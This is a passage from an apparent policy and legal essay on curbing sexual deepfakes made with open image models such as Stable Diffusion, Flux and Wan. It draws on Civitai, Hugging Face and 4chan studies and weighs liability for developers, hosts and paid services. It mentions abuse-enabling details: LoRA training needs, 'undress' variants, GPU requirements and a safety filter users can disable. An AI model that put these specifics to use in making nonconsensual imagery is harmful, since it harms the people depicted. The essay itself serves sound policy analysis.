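The tags show whom a variant depicts but don't record how people use it. Uploaders tagged 14.5 per cent of the celebrity variants "sexy" but only 77 "nude". Some users surely made harmless pictures, but Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, so uploaders also had a reason to avoid the "nude" tag. The total looks sound because *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) reports a count of 33,804 based on a different marker, the site's "person of interest" flag.

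Civitai's users can tip one another in a virtual currency. Hawkins and colleagues put all the tips for these variants at roughly $1,500, or about 4 cents per variant, so most uploaders are probably hobbyists. A lawsuit might deter them if anyone could identify them. About half of the 2,804 uploaders had posted a single variant, while one had posted 975.

### What happened after Civitai's ban

Civitai's old rules covered the sample pictures on the site but did not clearly forbid a variant that would make sexual pictures after someone downloaded it. In May 2025 Civitai banned models made to recreate real people. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, attribute the ban to new regulations and pressure from payment processors. The ban is the clearest sign that payment processors can change the supply of variants, at least on a site that needs their services.

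Users responded by archiving more than 5,000 of the banned models and re-uploading them to Hugging Face, a much larger site that hosts AI models of every kind. Hugging Face's policy prohibited sexual content made without consent, but 404 Media, cited by Kamachee and colleagues, reported that some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

Five thousand is about one in seven of the celebrity variants that Hawkins and colleagues had counted. The ban therefore probably made most of these files harder to find, although copies may survive on smaller sites and private computers. Neither the Civitai nor the Hugging Face figures show whether people downloaded fewer variants afterwards, which matters most for victims.

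In May 2026 Kamachee and colleagues searched both sites for terms often associated with abusive models, such as "undress", "teen" and "realistic", and found more than 29,000 models. This is weak evidence that the ban failed, because "realistic" might also describe an ordinary portrait model.

### Who makes the pictures on 4chan

Download counts do not show which files people use to make fakes. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, instead examined posted images and videos. They collected 80,366 posts from 4chan's Adult Requests board over 41 days in early 2026 and used automatic detectors to find sexual fakes of real people. They counted 24,105, including 8,203 videos. They counted every video they could process as a fake because, in a sample of 200 checked by hand, over 98 per cent were AI-generated sexual content.

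A commercial detector estimated which model had made each item. It attributed about 42 per cent of the images it could assess to the Stable Diffusion family and 15 per cent to Flux. It attributed 66.5 per cent of the videos to Wan, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 7.3 per cent to Hunyuan, also downloadable. Together these models account for about 57 per cent of all the items. The true share could be higher, because the researchers did not try to attribute 2,363 images in which only the clothing had changed.

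Most of the people in the fakes, 55.8 per cent, were not celebrities. This affects what a ban should cover, because fakes of celebrities and of other people are made differently. A LoRA that reproduces one person needs about 20 photographs, so most such LoRAs depict famous women. For a classmate, one photograph is enough, since a general "undress" variant can alter it and a video model can animate it. A ban on models of named people therefore protects singers and actresses much better than it protects schoolgirls, because the files most dangerous to schoolgirls are not models of any named person.

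### One archive holds nearly all the sexual variants

People on the board also shared links to 4,216 variants, including 1,451 that their publishers openly described as sexual. One public archive held 98.7 per cent of those 1,451. Almost all the archive's files had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai, and 63 per cent had disappeared from the original site at least once. Cui and colleagues withheld the archive's name to avoid sending people there.

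That concentration looks like an opportunity for prosecutors. The archive needs a host and a web address like any other site, and an operator who preserves sexual models after other sites have removed them will struggle to claim ignorance. Kamachee and colleagues describe a similar unnamed archive, perhaps the same one, as a way to evade Civitai's moderation. However, the notice procedure in California's AB 621 may not cover the archive, because the procedure depends on a service whose primary purpose is making deepfakes, and the archive stores tools without making any pictures.

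Closing the archive would not delete the files, though. The archive could collect them only because people had kept copies through earlier deletions. A LoRA usually takes up a few hundred megabytes at most, so the whole sexual collection linked from the board would fit on a cheap external drive. The study also counted links, not copies, so thousands of other people may hold the same files while posters link to the archive for convenience.

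Closing the archive would therefore probably hinder newcomers, who would lose the catalogue until somebody rebuilt it, but have little effect on regulars, who would still have their files. When HackForums stopped carrying booter advertisements, attacks fell for 13 weeks, and a similar delay would be worthwhile. Repeating the 41-day count after a closure would show how much the archive mattered. Celebrity images should fall most, because they rely more on named variants.

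### DeCSS, Yuzu and gun plans

The DVD program DeCSS shows the limits of what a court can do about a file that has already spread. Film studios sued the publisher of *2600*, a hacker magazine, and in 2001 an appeals court upheld an order that barred the publisher from posting the program or linking to it, but the free code survived. The studios also won against 321 Studios, an American company that sold easy-to-use DVD-copying software in shops. A court could stop that product by acting against its owner, and the company closed in 2004.

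A company developed Yuzu, an open-source emulator that let people play Nintendo Switch games on a computer. Nintendo sued in February 2024, and within about a week the company agreed to pay $2.4 million and stop. Because the source code was public, volunteers soon published successors such as Suyu. After a notice from Nintendo, the code-sharing site GitHub removed more than 8,000 copies of the code. Another emulator, Ryujinx, closed that October after Nintendo contacted its developer.

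Emulators need constant work to run new games, so losing the paid developers makes the product worse over time. A LoRA that undresses people in images in 2026 will still do so in 2036 without further work, if someone keeps a copy of it and the base model it runs on. Enforcement that drives away paid developers would therefore have much less effect on a LoRA than on an emulator.

In 2013 the US State Department told the group Defense Distributed to withdraw its plans for the Liberator, a plastic pistol made mostly on a 3D printer, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. Anyone who wanted the pistol still had to print and assemble it, whereas a person with an image model and a suitable graphics card can make a fake image within minutes.

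Publishers in such disputes often argue that code is speech. American courts generally agree that source code is partly expressive, but they protect it only weakly because it also makes a machine do something. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) cites three appeals court rulings that took this view. One is the DeCSS case. In 2022, another court declined to block the ban on tools that bypass copy protection, which a security researcher had challenged in order to publish code. In 2024, a third upheld the conviction of a student whose program preserved and copied Islamic State propaganda. Choi also quotes the legal scholar Kyle Langvardt, who found that the government had won every case in which a rule interfered with expression only incidentally.

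Weights should get even less protection than source code, since programmers read code and nobody reads a file of several billion numbers. A written tutorial should get more protection than weights because it is addressed to people. One of the two guides that Cui and colleagues found on 4chan was a general tutorial for the Wan video model, not a guide to making fake nudes, so a state would have great difficulty banning it. A ban on models would still face the argument in xAI's case against Minnesota that the law depends on what a picture shows.

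### The five instruments against a copied file

Inducement depends on what a seller said and did, but someone else can copy a file without its description. By January 2025, people had downloaded a Civitai variant called "Nudify XL: Better Bodies" 363,060 times, according to Wagner and Cetinic. Its name is evidence of purpose, much like Kalem's advertisements. But another user could post the same file as "Body Detail 3" with no description. Under the standard in *Cox*, that user has probably not induced anyone. A court might not see the file as tailored to abuse either, because it can also make nude pictures of invented people.

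A ban on tools works better because it depends on the file's purpose, regardless of who posts it. The British and Tennessee bans on child abuse image generators also punish possession, and only a possession offence can apply to copies that nobody is distributing. Such an offence would be harder to justify for a model variant that generates nude images in general, because an adult might keep it to make lawful pictures.

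Aiding-and-abetting liability is a poor fit for the publisher of a file. Someone who posts a model variant for everyone and never hears from the people who download it is even further from the wrong than the gunmakers were in Mexico's lawsuit. The people on 4chan who turn requesters' photographs into fakes, however, are direct wrongdoers. Of the 61 most regular makers, 17 also gave advice on hardware, prompts or training. If one of them guides a requester through making a fake nude of a named classmate, that looks like the conscious help *Taamneh* requires.

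Limits on advertising do little here, because people don't buy advertisements for free files. Users find model variants through tags, rankings and links. Wagner and Cetinic reported that Civitai ran a leaderboard for people who made celebrity models, and a rule against promoting abusive tools could cover a host that rewards makers this way. Advertising limits matter more for paid work. Cui and colleagues found makers who seemed to use their free fakes as samples, adding a Discord or Telegram contact for private commissions.

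Pressure on intermediaries led to Civitai's ban, but such pressure works only if the target has a business to protect. Civitai needed card payments and had a reputation with investors. A free archive needs only a host and a web address, so payment companies have no leverage over it unless it takes donations or sells subscriptions.

### Four defendants

It is a mistake to speak of suing "open-source AI", because the people involved have very different amounts of knowledge, control and money.

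| Defendant | Link to users | What might work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the base model | None after release | A duty to build in safeguards before release | The model has many lawful uses, and older models remain available |
| Publisher of a purpose-built variant | Usually none | A ban on making or supplying such variants | Finding an anonymous person who earns nothing |
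| Site that hosts the variant | Uploaders' accounts and download records | Checks on uploads, and a duty to act on notices | Section 230, and files moving elsewhere |
| Seller of a paid service built on the model | Customers, payments and usage logs | Inducement, tool bans and payment cut-offs | Sellers hide or work abroad |

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, argue that the law should treat each component of an AI system separately, including weights, training data, system prompts and operating records. They say existing rules encourage the wrong kind of openness. A developer that releases powerful weights "as is" gives up control over them and can then argue that it did not cause what a stranger later did, while one that publishes its safety tests creates records that plaintiffs can use against it. Releasing weights may therefore carry the least legal risk, even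 though it is the hardest choice to reverse.

A company that hosts an image model keeps logs that a plaintiff can use, while a company that releases the same model as a file has no such logs. If only the host faces liability, the other company gains a legal advantage by giving up its ability to prevent abuse.

Choi reaches a similar conclusion from the law on donated food and blood. American courts have largely abandoned charitable immunity, a rule that once protected charities from negligence claims. Choi (2026) argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that special treatment for open-source AI revives this discredited idea, and that generosity does not remove the duty to take reasonable care. In an earlier article, Choi proposes applying negligence both to people who donate code and to the sites that host it, which Choi compares to food banks and blood banks.

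The comparison with donated food works better for hosts than for publishers of abusive variants. Tainted food harms the person who eats it, which the donor didn't want, whereas a nudify variant does what its recipient wants and harms someone else. Asking whether the variant's maker took reasonable care makes little sense, and a ban on the tool is a more natural rule. Negligence is more useful for hosts like Hugging Face or Civitai, which receive thousands of files from strangers and could check them.

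Choi suggests verifying uploaders' identities, among other checks. Hosts would then know who published each model, which would raise the chance of a sanction from almost nothing. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hosts could demand proof of consent before accepting a model of a real person, and ban the accounts that upload the most. Civitai showed that it could screen files when it chose to. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images, and Hawkins and colleagues found no variants designed to make photorealistic pictures of minors.

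Section 230 limits what a state can require of a site that hosts other people's files, because hosting resembles publishing. It may protect a site less when the site helps make the file. Civitai reported that users trained 446,000 LoRAs through its site in 2024. A site that supplies the software and computing to train a model of a real woman helps make that model.

The case for some protection is strongest for small projects. Nobel and colleagues warn that individuals and small teams can't afford to fight lawsuits, so broad liability could leave open development to large companies. Atkinson's *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (2025) proposes holding open and closed systems to the same standards, with a narrow safe harbour for genuine non-commercial research that meets set criteria. The limit to genuine research is essential because most publishers of sexual variants are also non-commercial, and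 exempting everyone who earns nothing would protect the people the law most needs to reach.

### Can the base model's developer reduce abuse?

A developer that releases weights can still decide what the model learns before release. Stability AI included large amounts of pornography when it trained the first version of Stable Diffusion, and filtered adult content out of the data for version 2. On Civitai, Kamachee and colleagues found 37,075 sexually tagged variants of the first version, only 186 of version 2, and 19,015 of SDXL, the company's next major model.

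Those totals exaggerate the effect of the filter because version 2 had few variants of any kind. It had about 930 without sexual tags, compared with about 76,000 for version 1. The ratio of sexual to other variants still fell substantially, from 0.49 to 0.20, or by about 60 per cent, though changes in the model's design or its users' tastes may explain part of the drop. Users who disliked version 2 could also keep using version 1, so the filter may have moved abuse without reducing it.

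The developer lost popularity by adding the filter, so liability could matter as a reason to include one. Arkansas passed a law in April 2025 that lets its attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make unlawful deepfakes if the developer had no reasonable safeguards. Alibaba and Stability AI are identifiable companies with assets, unlike most people further down the distribution chain, so the threat of a penalty could change what they release.

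A court would have to decide what counts as a reasonable safeguard in a model that users can edit. Stable Diffusion came with a filter that blocked nude images, but users could turn it off by changing the code. Filtering the training data is harder to undo, because the user has to teach the model what it never learned. Developers can also train a finished model to lose an ability, and one such method withstood up to 2,500 steps of retraining on sexual images. Alibaba reported filtering Wan's training data, yet most of the videos in the 4chan study were made with Wan, so a developer's statement that it filtered the data should not be enough to show that its safeguards were reasonable.

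A better test is to retrain the model on sexual images before release and measure how much effort that takes. Kamachee and colleagues examined ten developers of popular video models, and none reported doing this. Requiring developers to run the test and publish the result would cost a large company little but might burden a university group.

Kamachee and colleagues reject the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument that safeguards on new models achieve nothing while the old ones remain available. They reply that even small obstacles deter casual users, citing research in which removing pirate links from search results raised lawful sales by 11 to 14 per cent. Older models also lose appeal as newer ones improve, because users of fakes want realistic pictures and video. If most leading developers added safeguards to each new generation, the models available for abuse would lag behind the state of the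 art. If one popular developer did not, its model would become the standard tool for abuse, as Wan has for video.

### Do customers want a model or a button?

The argument for pursuing paid services is that most people who want a fake nude don't want to install software, choose a model and learn to write prompts. If the one-click sites closed, many of these people would give up, even though the model files would still be free.

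The 4chan study offers some support. Users posted 16,876 requests in 41 days, and the researchers could match only 22.6 per cent of them to a reply, though the true rate is probably higher because the matching relied on faces. Thousands of people still asked strangers for fakes on a board that carried links to free models and guides. Although every tool was free, 61 regular makers produced a fifth of all the fakes, and the ten busiest produced about 13.5 per cent.

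The difference in scale supports the same conclusion. The board receives about 12,000 requests a month, while the 181 nudifier sites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted had about 40 million visitors a month. The two figures are not equivalent, because posting a request takes more effort than opening a page, but the second is more than three thousand times the first. If the sites closed, some of their visitors might start using the board or local software. Even one in a hundred would be 400,000 people a month, far more than the board's volunteers could serve.

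Doing it oneself is getting easier, however. Hawkins and colleagues found tutorials for training a person-specific LoRA in about 15 minutes with as few as 20 photographs and a 24-gigabyte graphics card. Making images with SDXL takes only 8 gigabytes, which many gaming computers have. The Wan guide on 4chan claimed to cut the time for one video from 50 minutes to five. Each improvement that lawful artists want also helps people who make fakes, and AI agents that can install and configure software on request are removing much of the remaining difficulty.

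Enforcers have more time to act on video than on still images. The video model Wan 2.1 needs about 24 gigabytes of memory, more than most home computers have, so people who want videos will depend on hosted services or volunteers for longer. A phone app that ran an uncensored image model without a server would end that dependence for still images. App stores could refuse the app, but users can install Android apps from other sources.

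The convenience argument is therefore good today but likely to weaken. Closing paid services may prevent many of the fakes made by schoolchildren, who often have only a phone, no money and little patience, while hardly affecting those made by determined stalkers, who will spend an evening on a tutorial.

### Minnesota's exemption for skill

Minnesota wrote a version of the convenience argument into law with HF 1606, which targets products that do the work for the customer and exempts tools that require the user's technical skill. For open models, the exemption depends less on the weights than on the software around them. The same copy of SDXL might be exempt when a user has to write a script, choose settings and correct the result by hand, but not when a program adds an "undress" button.

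The person who packages a model into an easy-to-use product bears the risk, and the researcher who posted the weights probably doesn't, which fits the idea of treating components separately. The packager also knows what the product is for. But whoever publishes the weights can't control how others package them later, and the statute doesn't say whether a court should judge the required skill as of the model's release or its use. If the date of use counts, a model could lose the exemption because a stranger wrote a convenient program for it.

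The ban applies to someone who "owns or controls" a website, program or service. A developer that has released its weights no longer controls the copies, so it could argue that it does not let anyone use them. A site that still offers the download is more exposed to liability, though it would rely on section 230 as a defense. A paid nudifier running a free model has no such argument.

As tools get easier to use, fewer will require skill, so the ban will cover more products without an amendment. The exemption for tools that require skill is a bigger problem when people make fakes for others. A skilled volunteer on 4chan can do by hand what the ban forbids a website to do automatically, and the requester needs no more skill than a user of the website would. The volunteer might still count as someone who controls a service and nudifies pictures for users, but would argue that the tool required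 skill. The legislature could prevent that defence by limiting the exemption to people who make pictures for themselves.
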